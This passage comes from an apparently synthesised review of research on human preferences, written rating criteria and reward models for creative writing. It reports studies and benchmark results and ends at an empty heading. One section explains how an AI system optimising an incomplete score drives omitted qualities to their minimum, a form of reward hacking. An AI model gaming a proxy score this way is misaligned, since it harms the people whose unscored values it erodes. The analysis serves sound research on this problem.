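Christopher Hsee's experiments are more directly relevant to functional reasons. In *Value Seeking and Prediction-Decision Inconsistency* (1999), he asked people about two chocolates, a small, cheap one shaped like a heart and a larger, more expensive one shaped like a cockroach. Fewer than half expected to enjoy the cockroach more, but about two thirds chose it.

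In *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) used "lay rationalism" to describe how people who want to decide sensibly give extra weight to price, measurable qualities and a product's main function. In one experiment, people considered two stereos, one with more power and one with a richer sound, and the researchers varied which quality they presented as objective. The objective quality counted for more when people chose a stereo than when they predicted which they would enjoy. Participants didn't have to write a justification, so people can give objective qualities extra weight even when no researcher asks for their reasons. The experiments don't show that people would have been happier following their predictions, because predictions of enjoyment can also be wrong.

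In *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods*, Erica Okada (2005) found that people tended to rate a pleasurable option more highly than a practical one when they saw each alone, but to choose the practical one when they saw both. Restaurant customers did the same with a rich dessert and a lighter one. Okada argues that pleasure is harder to justify, and that a practical alternative on the same menu makes the lack of a justification obvious. She inferred the need to justify from this pattern, and the diners didn't have to explain their orders to anyone.

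Comparing two options can distort choices even when neither is practical. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) point out that people usually choose by comparing options but then live with only one. In one of their scenarios, an amateur poet sells copies of a book. People who compared several sales figures expected to be noticeably happier selling 160 copies than 80, but those who considered only one of these figures reported about the same happiness whichever figure they considered.

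Preference models learn mostly from side-by-side comparisons, while a chatbot's user normally sees one answer. If these results carry over, raters will give too much weight to differences they notice only when comparing answers, such as one listing seven tips and the other five, and too little to qualities that are hard to justify, such as a pleasant tone. This is an inference from experiments on consumer goods, none of which tested chatbot answers.

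### Raters who must write a justification

Because Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that chose without explaining, *HelpSteer3-Preference* can't show whether the requirement changed anyone's choice.

Direct evidence on labelling comes from web search. Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues paid online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a query, and required some of them to support each judgement with an excerpt from the page (*Why Is That Relevant?*, 2016). Over about 10,000 judgements, the requirement improved reliability, and experienced workers took no longer. Having to point to evidence presumably discouraged careless answers.

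An experiment that Newell and Shanks describe is also reassuring. People learned to make predictions from several clues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings matched the weights calculated from their predictions. In a further experiment, giving the ratings did not change people's accuracy.

Someone else can check a relevance judgment or a prediction, unlike a preference for one painting over another. Written justifications therefore seem likely to improve labels for factual questions, code and mathematics, where answers can also be checked. For a short story or a message of condolence, the poster study suggests that asking for reasons would shift raters towards whichever text has merits they can name. Asking raters to score every attribute in a fixed set may also make good and bad answers look more alike, if raters respond as the students choosing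 courses did.

The order of choosing and explaining probably matters. In the jam and poster studies, people wrote their reasons before they chose. A rater who explains afterwards has already chosen when the reasons come to mind, but knowing that she will have to explain can still affect her choice. Itamar Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied what happens when a third product is added that is clearly worse than one of the original two. The original product that is clearly better than the new one tends to gain buyers, because people can now point to something it beats. The gain was larger among people who expected to justify their decision to others.

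A developer could measure the effect cheaply by asking only a random half of the raters to explain their choices, then comparing the two groups' choices. A difference wouldn't show which group chose better. To learn that, the developer would have to ask the raters later, as Wilson and colleagues did, how they liked what they had picked.

### Raters who read a model's explanation

Raters may also read reasons that a language model has written. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how such reasons affect common-sense judgements. They used 100 everyday questions, each with an accepted answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one argument or both, for a total of 3,000 ratings.

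| Change in people's average rating | Social questions | General-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer, argument against | −1.39 | −1.08 |
| Accepted answer, argument for | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| Wrong answer, argument against | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Wrong answer, argument for | +0.47 | +0.45 |

On the social questions, a single argument against the accepted answer lowered its rating from just above "likely" to just below "plausible". The arguments added no facts about the situation and only pointed to circumstances that might apply. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change could come from differences between the two groups of raters. But those differences can't explain why arguments for and against the same wrong answers moved the ratings in opposite directions.

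Arguments for an accepted answer *lowered* its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others to say no more than they need to, so when someone argues at length that an obvious thing is plausible, readers wonder whether it is only plausible. A written case for something people already like might weaken its appeal in a similar way, though this experiment dealt with likelihood rather than liking.

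In most conditions, language models were at least as easy to sway as people. Palta and colleagues gave 17 models the same material, and arguments in favour raised average ratings even for accepted answers. An LLM judge that reads a rationale before grading may therefore give higher grades to answers that come with a good argument.

People also seem to value an explanation partly because it sounds right. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) analysed people's choices between chatbot answers to mathematical and reasoning questions. Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the best predictors of people's preferences. Plausibility meant whether an explanation seemed believable "regardless of truth".

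## How much of a preference can be written down

The jam and poster experiments show that the reasons people give can fail to match their preferences, but they don't show how much of a preference a model misses when it has only written reasons. Spangher and colleagues measured this for texts such as short stories, jokes, research papers and computer code. They compared models limited to written criteria with a model trained directly on people's choices. The articulability gap is the difference in how well the two predict what people choose.

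Their data contain 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, arranged into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Almost all the judgements are observed choices that no researcher asked for, such as a conference accepting a paper, a newspaper putting a story on its homepage, or readers upvoting a joke. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals such as upvotes and likes. The main comparisons cover 28 of the 42 tasks.

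### Three models of the same choices

The first model uses only programmed checks, computer programs that always give the same result for the same text. One check for a proposed software change is whether it makes a failing test pass.

The second model adds written criteria, and an LLM judge scores each text on one criterion at a time. For stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction from suggested ideas, the most useful criteria included a rhythm that works when the story is read aloud and small tensions that keep people reading. Neither is a functional reason, so written criteria can cover more than practical qualities. The model learns from people's choices how much each criterion should count, unlike the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues tested.

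The third, which Spangher and colleagues call the full model, is Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, trained on the texts and the choices. It can use anything in a text that helps predict what people chose, whether or not anyone has a name for it. One version also received the scores on the criteria, and the researchers reported whichever version predicted better. The full model closely resembles a preference model, except that it learned from single texts labelled as chosen or not chosen instead of from pairs.

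To compare the models, the researchers used a measure called AUC (area under the curve). Pick one chosen text and one unchosen text at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the chosen one a higher score, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect prediction earns 1. For upvotes on stories, the AUC was 0.609 with programmed checks, 0.665 with checks and written criteria, and 0.792 with the full model. The articulability gap is therefore 0.792 − 0.665, or 0.127. The share of predictable preference that the criteria cover is

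(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

This is a share of what the full model can predict, which is less than everything people agree on. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the full model predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.881 for the average recommendation of a random half of each paper's reviewers. The reviewers have an advantage because their recommendations feed into the decision, but the full model clearly misses something too.

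### The search for criteria

A gap means little if the researchers failed to think of good criteria, so they used four automatic methods to search for them. In most of these, they showed a language model examples of chosen and unchosen texts and asked what separates them. The researchers also drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. They then rewrote the instructions for each criterion until the judge's scores stopped improving on a measure that ignored people's choices.

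For upvotes on stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. To estimate what a longer search would have added, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If most of the criteria in the latest round of searching are repeats, few remain to be found. The formula for the missing value is

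G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the improvement in AUC from the last round and μ is the fraction of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and 40% of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria would add at most 0.004 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.003. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) covers this kind of estimate in more detail.

The formula assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested the formula by stopping seven of their searches early at 30 points, and the later gains never exceeded the estimate. But in some tasks the estimate is too large to show whether undiscovered criteria explain the gap. For papers that a conference selected for a spotlight or a talk, undiscovered criteria could add as much as 0.086, more than the whole gap of 0.050.

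### Results by field

| What people decided | Programmed checks (AUC) | Checks and written criteria (AUC) | Full model (AUC) | Share the criteria cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US agency responded to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| A BBC article was among the most read | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Readers upvoted a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Readers upvoted a mathematics answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
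| A software project accepted a change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| A conference accepted a paper | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Other researchers cited a paper heavily | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Readers upvoted a story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The full model predicted preferences better than the written criteria did in 26 of the 28 tasks, though often only slightly, so a model trained on choices picks up some of what written criteria miss. On average, the criteria covered about 61% of predictable preference for academic papers and fiction, and 85% to 89% in the other fields.

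Automatic checks miss part of what people prefer even in mathematics and code, where developers rely on them most often. Checks on correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, probably because most of the answers were correct. Criteria such as brevity, clarity and an argument with no missing steps predicted acceptance better.

Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. In the median humour task, programmed checks covered only 30% of predictable preference, but written criteria covered 85%. Two of the strongest criteria for jokes were misdirection followed by a reveal, and "virality/shareability". The second nearly restates the question of which jokes people prefer. A judge that can tell which jokes people will share must already have a sense of what is funny, which the criterion doesn't explain. The result therefore shows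 that a short phrase is enough to get a useful score from a language model, but not that anyone can explain a joke's appeal.

Some gaps come from combining groups with different standards. In one task, the models predicted which posts moderators had removed from four Reddit forums about books and fiction. With the forums combined, the criteria model reached an AUC of 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers let the same criteria have different weights in each forum, the AUC rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of the gap therefore came from differences between forums in which written criteria mattered, rather than from reasons that can't be written down. This is a case of hidden context, since the criteria model had no information about which forum a post came from. In eight other tasks, however, fitting a separate model to each subfield did not close the gap.

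### Experts and crowds

Written criteria matched the choices of experts selecting a few winners better than they matched crowd votes. The median gap was 0.022 for expert selections, 0.044 for decisions to accept or reject, and 0.047 for votes and similar signals. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement (correlation 0.46 across the 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues link this to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

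The clearest contrast is in fiction, where the criteria covered 57% of predictable preference for upvotes but predicted an annual list of the best very short stories at least as well as the full model did. Neither model predicted the list well (0.605 for the criteria and 0.593 for the full model), and the full model may have had too few examples to learn the editors' taste, since the list provided only 1,568 stories, compared with about 77,000 for training the upvote model. The differences were small among research papers, where the criteria covered 64% for spotlights and talks, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Experts may well choose by standards that are easier to state, perhaps because they have to defend their choices, but the number of people involved explains only about 15% of the variation between tasks.

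### Posting times and other misleading cues

A model trained on choices can also score well by relying on cues that don't explain those choices. For example, horror prompts might attract both more first-person stories and more votes, and a model could then learn to favor first-person narration even if readers don't. The researchers looked for such cues by testing whether a feature reflected something outside the text, whether it was merely correlated with another feature, and whether a language model rated it irrelevant to quality. To test their method, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the upvoted jokes and 15% of the others, and the method detected the mark. They then deleted the cues, compared only texts that shared them, or subtracted their estimated effect from the scores.

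After this adjustment for 70 cues, the full model's AUC for stories fell from 0.792 to 0.737. The criteria's AUC was 0.665, so the share they cover would rise from 57% to 70%. The adjusted full model still beat the criteria in only 3 of 13 tasks. The comparison is harsh because it adjusts the full model's score but not the criteria's. It also removes some real quality. For example, if longer stories are better partly because they have room to develop, adjusting for length removes some of that benefit. Still, the result leaves the size of the gap uncertain in most of these tasks.

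Timing is a particular problem for votes because early stories get more readers and so more votes. A story's posting time and place in the posting order predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. When the researchers gave both models this timing information, the gap for stories shrank from 0.097 to 0.037. When they instead compared stories posted at a similar point in the order, the gap was between 0.057 and 0.089. All these estimates are above zero, so readers do seem to like something in the stories that the criteria miss, but the effect is probably smaller than the headline gap of 0.127.

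### What the criteria miss

Two people who read texts with large gaps most often noticed clear writing, a twist or novelty. In a more detailed analysis, in which language models helped describe the texts, 60% of the upvoted mathematics answers that the criteria underrated gave a hint and left the rest to the person asking, compared with 20% of similar upvoted answers that the criteria rated well. Complete derivations scored higher on the criteria, but readers sometimes preferred a hint.

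A rubric writer might add "gives a helpful hint" to the list. The researchers tried adding such descriptions, and the gap shrank in only 6 of 15 tasks, by at most 0.025. Hints were also common among answers that readers didn't upvote, so a general preference for hints predicts almost nothing. People can see that a particular hint was the right reply to a particular question, but nobody has found a rule for when a hint is better than a full solution.

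Another experiment suggests that much of what the criteria miss can be put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how many votes it had received. The researchers then trained a model on the descriptions and the votes. With all the training data, it reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the stories themselves. The criteria reached 0.665, so the descriptions kept 77% of the stories' advantage over the criteria. In a smaller test, removing all praise and criticism from the descriptions made hardly any difference.

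The model learned what readers like from tens of thousands of votes, since a neutral plot summary doesn't contain that information. For stories, then, the main difficulty is stating which combinations of ordinary, describable features readers will enjoy. An unstated reason might be a combination that no reader could state as a rule, even though each feature in it is easy to name. Qualities such as the sound of the prose could contribute only to the last quarter of the advantage, which needs the full text.

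### Choosing by written criteria

Differences in AUC are hard to picture, so Spangher and colleagues also measured how often each model's top-scoring text was one that people had chosen. They used 523 sets of stories. The stories in each set answered the same prompt, and only some had been upvoted. The full model's top-scoring story was upvoted in 73% of sets, compared with 67% for the criteria and 54% for a random pick. They call the 6-point difference between the full model and the criteria "selection regret". For accepted answers to mathematics questions, it was 7 points.

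Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks, although some of these had ten or fewer sets. The only task with negative regret was voting on captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, where none of the models could see the cartoon. Regret also tended to rise when the researchers deleted criteria. The rise depended more on how much predictive power the list lost than on which criteria they deleted.

These tests used texts that people had written and judged. AI developers need to score texts that a model has written, so the researchers also generated stories, jokes and mathematics answers with several language models and mixed in human ones. In each of 852 such pools, they checked where the full model ranked the text that the criteria scored highest, and where the criteria ranked the text that the full model scored highest.

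Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by written criteria loses unstated preferences. Their main text reports that the text the full model scored highest had a percentile rank of about 0.7 under the criteria, while the text the criteria scored highest had a rank of only 0.6 under the full model. Their detailed results show a much smaller difference, 0.71 against 0.69, and for mathematics answers the order was reversed. The text chosen by the criteria also ranked far better than a random pick, which would average about 0.5. So choosing by criteria usually gave a text that the full model also scored well, though not the one it scored highest.

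Even a clear asymmetry would be hard to interpret, because nobody asked people which of the generated texts they preferred. Only a quarter of the stories in the pools built from 402 story prompts were written by humans, but the story that scored highest was human-written 74% of the time under the criteria and 55% of the time under the full model. The full model was trained only on stories people had posted on Reddit, so its scores may be less reliable for machine-written ones.

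Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria gave more credit than the full model did for rising action, payoff and dialogue, and less for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. If a developer trained a chatbot to score well on the criteria, its stories might become eventful and flat. Spangher and colleagues did not do this training. They only picked the highest-scoring text from a small pool, which optimizes for the score much less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

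### When a score omits something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) mathematically analyse a case with much stronger pressure, where an AI system raises its score as far as it can. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the score includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

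Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little without lowering the score, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts toward the score. The score would rise, so the process would not have finished.

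In an invented example, a writer has 10 units of effort to divide between plot (a) and prose (b). Readers value the result at ln a + ln b, so each extra unit spent on either adds less than the one before. The score counts only plot, and prose must get at least 0.1 units. The writer starts with 3 units unused.

| Plot (a) | Prose (b) | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
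| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Raising the score helps readers at first, because the writer can improve the plot with spare effort. Readers do best when plot and prose are both at 5. After that, every improvement in plot makes the prose worse, and by 9 and 1 readers are worse off than they were at the start. The score rises at every step, so it doesn't show when readers begin to lose out. If prose could fall to 0.001, the final value would be −4.6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, raising any attribute far enough must eventually use resources worth more than the gain, and an attribute left out of the score must be able to fall far enough.

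The theorems depend on a trade-off that real texts don't always involve. A more skilful writer may improve both plot and prose, in which case selecting for plot also selects for prose. That would explain why the drafts that scored best on the criteria also ranked fairly well under the full model. The trade-off becomes severe only once the easy improvements have run out, which is more likely to happen in a long training run than when choosing among twenty drafts.

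A score trained on choices includes some of what the criteria omit. If readers' votes partly reflect prose, the preference model will give prose some weight, and the optimum will no longer have prose at its lowest level. But the result still applies to anything the choices don't reveal at all, such as the religious replies that no rater had a chance to choose.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its original version is a crude form of this remedy. The other is to revise the score regularly to include the attributes people care most about at the time. In the example, someone who checked the stories at 7 and 3 would notice the weak prose and add it to the score.

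Adding the wrong thing to a score can also do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a constructed example in which a system gets a small reward for a step that is useful only for reaching a goal. It then gets the most reward by staying at that step and never pursuing the goal. A rubric that gives points for citing sources, when the real aim is accuracy, carries a similar risk.

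### Judges, changing tastes and the limits of text

The articulability gap depends on who reads the criteria. The main judge was Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open model from Google. The researchers estimated that better instructions would add at most 0.05 to the AUC and a perfect judge at most 0.031. The second figure is extrapolated from existing judges, and a much stronger model might get more from a phrase like "the rhythm holds". No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might produce one that works better than the automatically generated ones.

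An LLM judge can also do better without written criteria. When the researchers asked it whether a research paper would be highly cited, its answers had an AUC of 0.835, well above that of the criteria, though it may have recognised some famous papers. The same kind of question about stories gave an AUC of only 0.607, below that of the criteria, so an LLM judge's general impression is not a reliable substitute for people's choices.

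What a model learns from choices can go out of date. The researchers retrained the full model on jokes from before 2019 and tested it on jokes from 2019 and 2020. Its advantage over the criteria fell from 0.060 to 0.007, while the criteria predicted about as well as before. Part of the drop could be because the model had fewer jokes to train on. The advantage barely changed for conference papers. Where tastes change quickly, as they do with jokes, a developer would need to keep collecting choices to keep this advantage.

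Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they do not call it tacit knowledge. A difference between two models can't show what any reader could say about their preferences. Nobody asked the voters to explain their taste, and some might have done so quite well.

All the models saw only text, so the study provides little evidence about bodily sensation. In one small experiment, the researchers used transcripts of 72 *Saturday Night Live* sketches to predict which were broadcast and which were cut after the dress rehearsal. Neither the checks nor the criteria did detectably better than guessing. The sample is too small to prove that the scripts were uninformative, but the transcripts left out the performances, which the producers had watched in front of an audience.

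## Reward models tested on stories

The full model in Spangher and colleagues' study learned from readers' votes on stories and was then tested on similar stories. AI developers more often use general-purpose reward models, which learn mostly from people's choices between chatbot answers. In many of those pairs, one answer is worse because it is wrong, unsafe or off topic. A model can predict such choices without learning what makes a story good. Researchers have therefore built tests in which correctness doesn't determine which answer is better.

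### When both texts are correct

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study by the technology company ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. The writing tasks cover 51 categories, from science fiction and poetry to cover letters. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every task. A program removed answers with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (irrelevant or incoherent) to 3 (creative and good enough to publish). The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the two texts' scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not too different.

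Standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The three reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose averaged about 65% across English and Chinese. The study's headline figure for this type, 81.8%, is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two scored between 50% and 63%.

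The 52.7% isn't very reliable either. It covers four models, including one designed to grade mathematics. That model's published English scores are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. The best of the four scored 62.6% on English, level with the second-best reasoning model. The advantage of reasoning therefore depends largely on one strong model, and the study doesn't show whether its reasoning or its training data made it strong.

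Length could also have helped some models. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so the pairs were less closely matched than the study's summary suggests.

Scores varied widely between genres. The mathematics model picked the preferred text in 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs and 61.5% of Chinese role-playing pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the LLM judges, scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. Some of this variation is noise. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs, and 18.2% is two of them. Random guessing would give a result at least that lopsided about one time in 15. Noise is a weaker explanation for the low scores on English scripts, because 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50% on the roughly 23 pairs. Their scores aren't independent, since they all judged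 the same pairs, but they seem to have shared a preference in scripts that the annotators didn't have.

If models were better at judging practical writing than imaginative writing, they should score higher on the benchmark's functional documents, such as cover letters and product manuals, than on its fiction. The LLM judges averaged 62% on functional documents and 53% on fiction in English, but 46% and 66% in Chinese. This is only an indirect test, because people can prefer one cover letter to another for its tone, but it gives no sign that models are generally better at judging practical writing.

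### Models trained on stories

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that also supplied Spangher and colleagues' stories. The preferred story in each pair was the one with more upvotes. The researchers used only pairs in which the preferred story had been posted later, so that extra time to collect votes couldn't explain its lead. They also balanced the pairs so that the preferred story was the shorter one as often as the longer one, which removed length as a cue.

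After training on 43,827 pairs, the best standard reward model agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM judge without this training, reached 73%. Readers tended to prefer stories with a character's inner thoughts, storytelling that refers to itself, and witty or dark dialogue, while long explanations of an invented world counted against a story. None of these features is a functional reason for a preference. A simple model using 32 such features predicted 61% of the choices, so readers' taste could be partly described, as the articulability gap for stories would suggest.

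The reward model that scored 78% was less accurate on other writing. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare the stories the model scored highest and lowest. People preferred the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. On five other tests, mostly of AI-written or edited text, the model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%.

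*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a test of 1,133 sets of four stories. A model must pick the preferred story in each set, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%. The best existing dedicated reward model scored 49.7%, and four others scored below 25%.

The researchers then trained two reward models of their own, starting from different language models, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. In roughly 30,000 of these pairs, a person had written the preferred story and a language model had rewritten it with deliberate flaws to make the rejected one. StoryReward-Qwen scored 75.0% on StoryRMB, and the other model scored 61.4%.

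StoryReward-Qwen may have improved partly by learning to recognise human prose, since existing models did much worse on sets where the preferred story was human-written. But it also did well when a language model had written every story. People ranked 16 such stories for each of about 100 prompts. StoryReward-Qwen's pick ranked higher than that of each of five other reward models in 68% to 75% of cases, and lower in 14% to 26%.

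### Why the scores differ

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench | StoryRMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the texts | Language models | Reddit users | Mostly language models, some people |
| Whose preferences counted | Trained annotators | Reddit voters | Language models, with people checking |
| Task | Pick one of two | Pick one of two | Pick one of four |
| Best existing model | 81.8% (English only) | 73% | 66.3% |
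| Best model the researchers trained | – | 78% | 75.0% |

The StoryRMB scores look lower partly because a model has to rank the right story above three others instead of one. If GPT-4o's mistakes were independent, its score of 66.3% would correspond to choosing the right story in 87% of one-to-one comparisons. The percentage would be lower if its mistakes tended to occur together.

Training data explains much of the rest. The standard reward models in WritingPreferenceBench were trained on general data, while those in LitBench were trained on tens of thousands of choices by the same community whose votes they had to predict. A model that outputs only a score can therefore learn a good deal about taste, as long as the choices it is trained on depend on taste.

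Another difference is that WritingPreferenceBench excluded texts with serious errors and LitBench did not. This probably matters less than it seems, because Fein and colleagues read 50 LitBench pairs and found that bad grammar and incoherence seldom set the losing story apart.

Preferences also depend on the judge's expertise. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that in one condition, experts preferred human writing to AI writing 82.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for lay judges. Lay judges often said that a text flowed well or was easier to follow. Experts talked more about the narrator's perspective and the characters' inner lives. A reward model that favours clarity could predict lay readers' preferences correctly and still miss most of what experts care about.

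Language models have their own preferences about stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and AI-written stories largely indistinguishable in quality, but an LLM judge strongly favoured the AI-written ones without being told who wrote them. Four language models first chose most of the preferred stories in StoryRMB, so GPT-4o may have scored well there partly because its preferences are similar to theirs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also several generations old, and newer judges may do better on all three tests.

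### Whether written reasoning helps

LitBench seems to contradict WritingPreferenceBench on reasoning. Fein and colleagues trained some reward models to answer just "A" or "B", and the best of these also reached about 78% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained such models on GPT-4.1's explanations to write an explanation before answering. Even within WritingPreferenceBench, LLM judges designed to reason did no better than the others (the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was 0.08).

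How a model learns to reason may explain part of the conflict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a small judge on LitBench stories in several ways. Copying a larger model's reasoning raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts but gave the judge no reasoning to copy, raised it to 83.2%. At every size they tried, judges trained this way to reason were more accurate than judges that only gave an answer. These figures can't be compared with LitBench's 78%, because they measure agreement with a larger model, which agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs.

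However, the more accurate judges did not produce better story-writing models. Raychev and colleagues used the judges' choices to train language models to write stories, and the models trained with the answer-only judges were rated higher in seven of eight settings. The same larger model did the rating, and because it also answers without reasoning, it may share the answer-only judges' preferences. In a small check with a different judge, stories from the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show which side was better.

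In one of these settings, 94% of the stories by the writer trained with an answer-only judge had the same opening line, yet the larger model rated them highly. Readers would soon tire of that line, but a judge cannot penalise it when both stories in a pair start with it, as with other features that do not differ within a pair.

Explanations written by people seem to add little. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 critiques from HelpSteer3, whose raters had to explain their choices. Training a judge to imitate the critiques lowered its accuracy on LitBench from 67.0% to 63.8%. A more elaborate method, which turned the critiques into checklists and rewarded the judge for covering their points, raised accuracy to 69.6%, but a standard method based on pairwise preferences reached 69.3%. On a smaller model, the checklist method's lead over the standard method was 1.4 points.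 In the same tests, RM-R1-14B, a larger relative of the model that did well on WritingPreferenceBench, scored 65.1% on LitBench, below the 69.8% of an older reward model that gives only a score.

Reasoning can help a model predict taste, but no study here shows that it does so reliably. In *RMGAP* (2026), a reward model that gives only a score did slightly better on writing than on reasoning tasks (67.7% against 65.9%), while one that generates its verdict as text did worse on writing than on reasoning (62.4% against 65.7%). *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% agreement for a judge that first writes criteria suited to each request. It probably used the same test as LitBench, because its scores for rival models match LitBench's.

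A model's written reasoning also doesn't necessarily show why it chose as it did. *What is Good?* (2026) compares a language model's stated reasons for literary quality with how its scores changed when particular features of a passage got worse. Weakening the structure lowered the scores by 2.8 points and weakening the voice by 2.3, but simplifying the vocabulary lowered them by only 0.4. The model's stated reasons did not always match these effects, a mismatch similar to the one Nisbett and Wilson found in their experiments with people.

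### Length, lists and jargon

A reward model can also go wrong by giving too much weight to features that are easy to detect. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to create 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

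On average, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to favor it (+0.36). The models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too.

The models probably learned these preferences from small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, yet the models came to favour jargon far more than people did. Similarly, when Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on LitBench without balancing story lengths, it strongly preferred longer stories.

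Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the training overcorrected. The method requires someone to identify the feature first, and it doesn't teach the model about any quality the model has missed.

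### Legible reasons or shortcuts

The reward models often preferred vague answers, which a preference for legible reasons doesn't explain. A vague answer gives the reader less to check, and "it doesn't tell me anything specific" is a legible, functional reason to reject it. Jargon doesn't fit this explanation either, since people can easily say that a text is hard to understand. Legible reasons could still explain the preference for lists and length, since anyone can see a list or count words.

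These biases are therefore better described as shortcuts, like the misleading cues that Spangher and colleagues looked for in their data. Some may be features that look practical, but a model can just as well learn to reward flattery, which appeals to feelings.

The two problems could still reinforce each other. The poster study suggests that having to explain a choice pushes people towards merits they can name. If raters respond the same way, they may choose a neatly organised answer slightly more often, and a reward model may then exaggerate that preference. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' main experiments also had to justify their choices in detail, so their judgements may differ somewhat from ordinary users'.

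Developers need different remedies for the two problems. Balancing the training pairs can remove a shortcut such as length, but a model can learn to reward a story's voice only from choices that voice influenced.

### Images and sound

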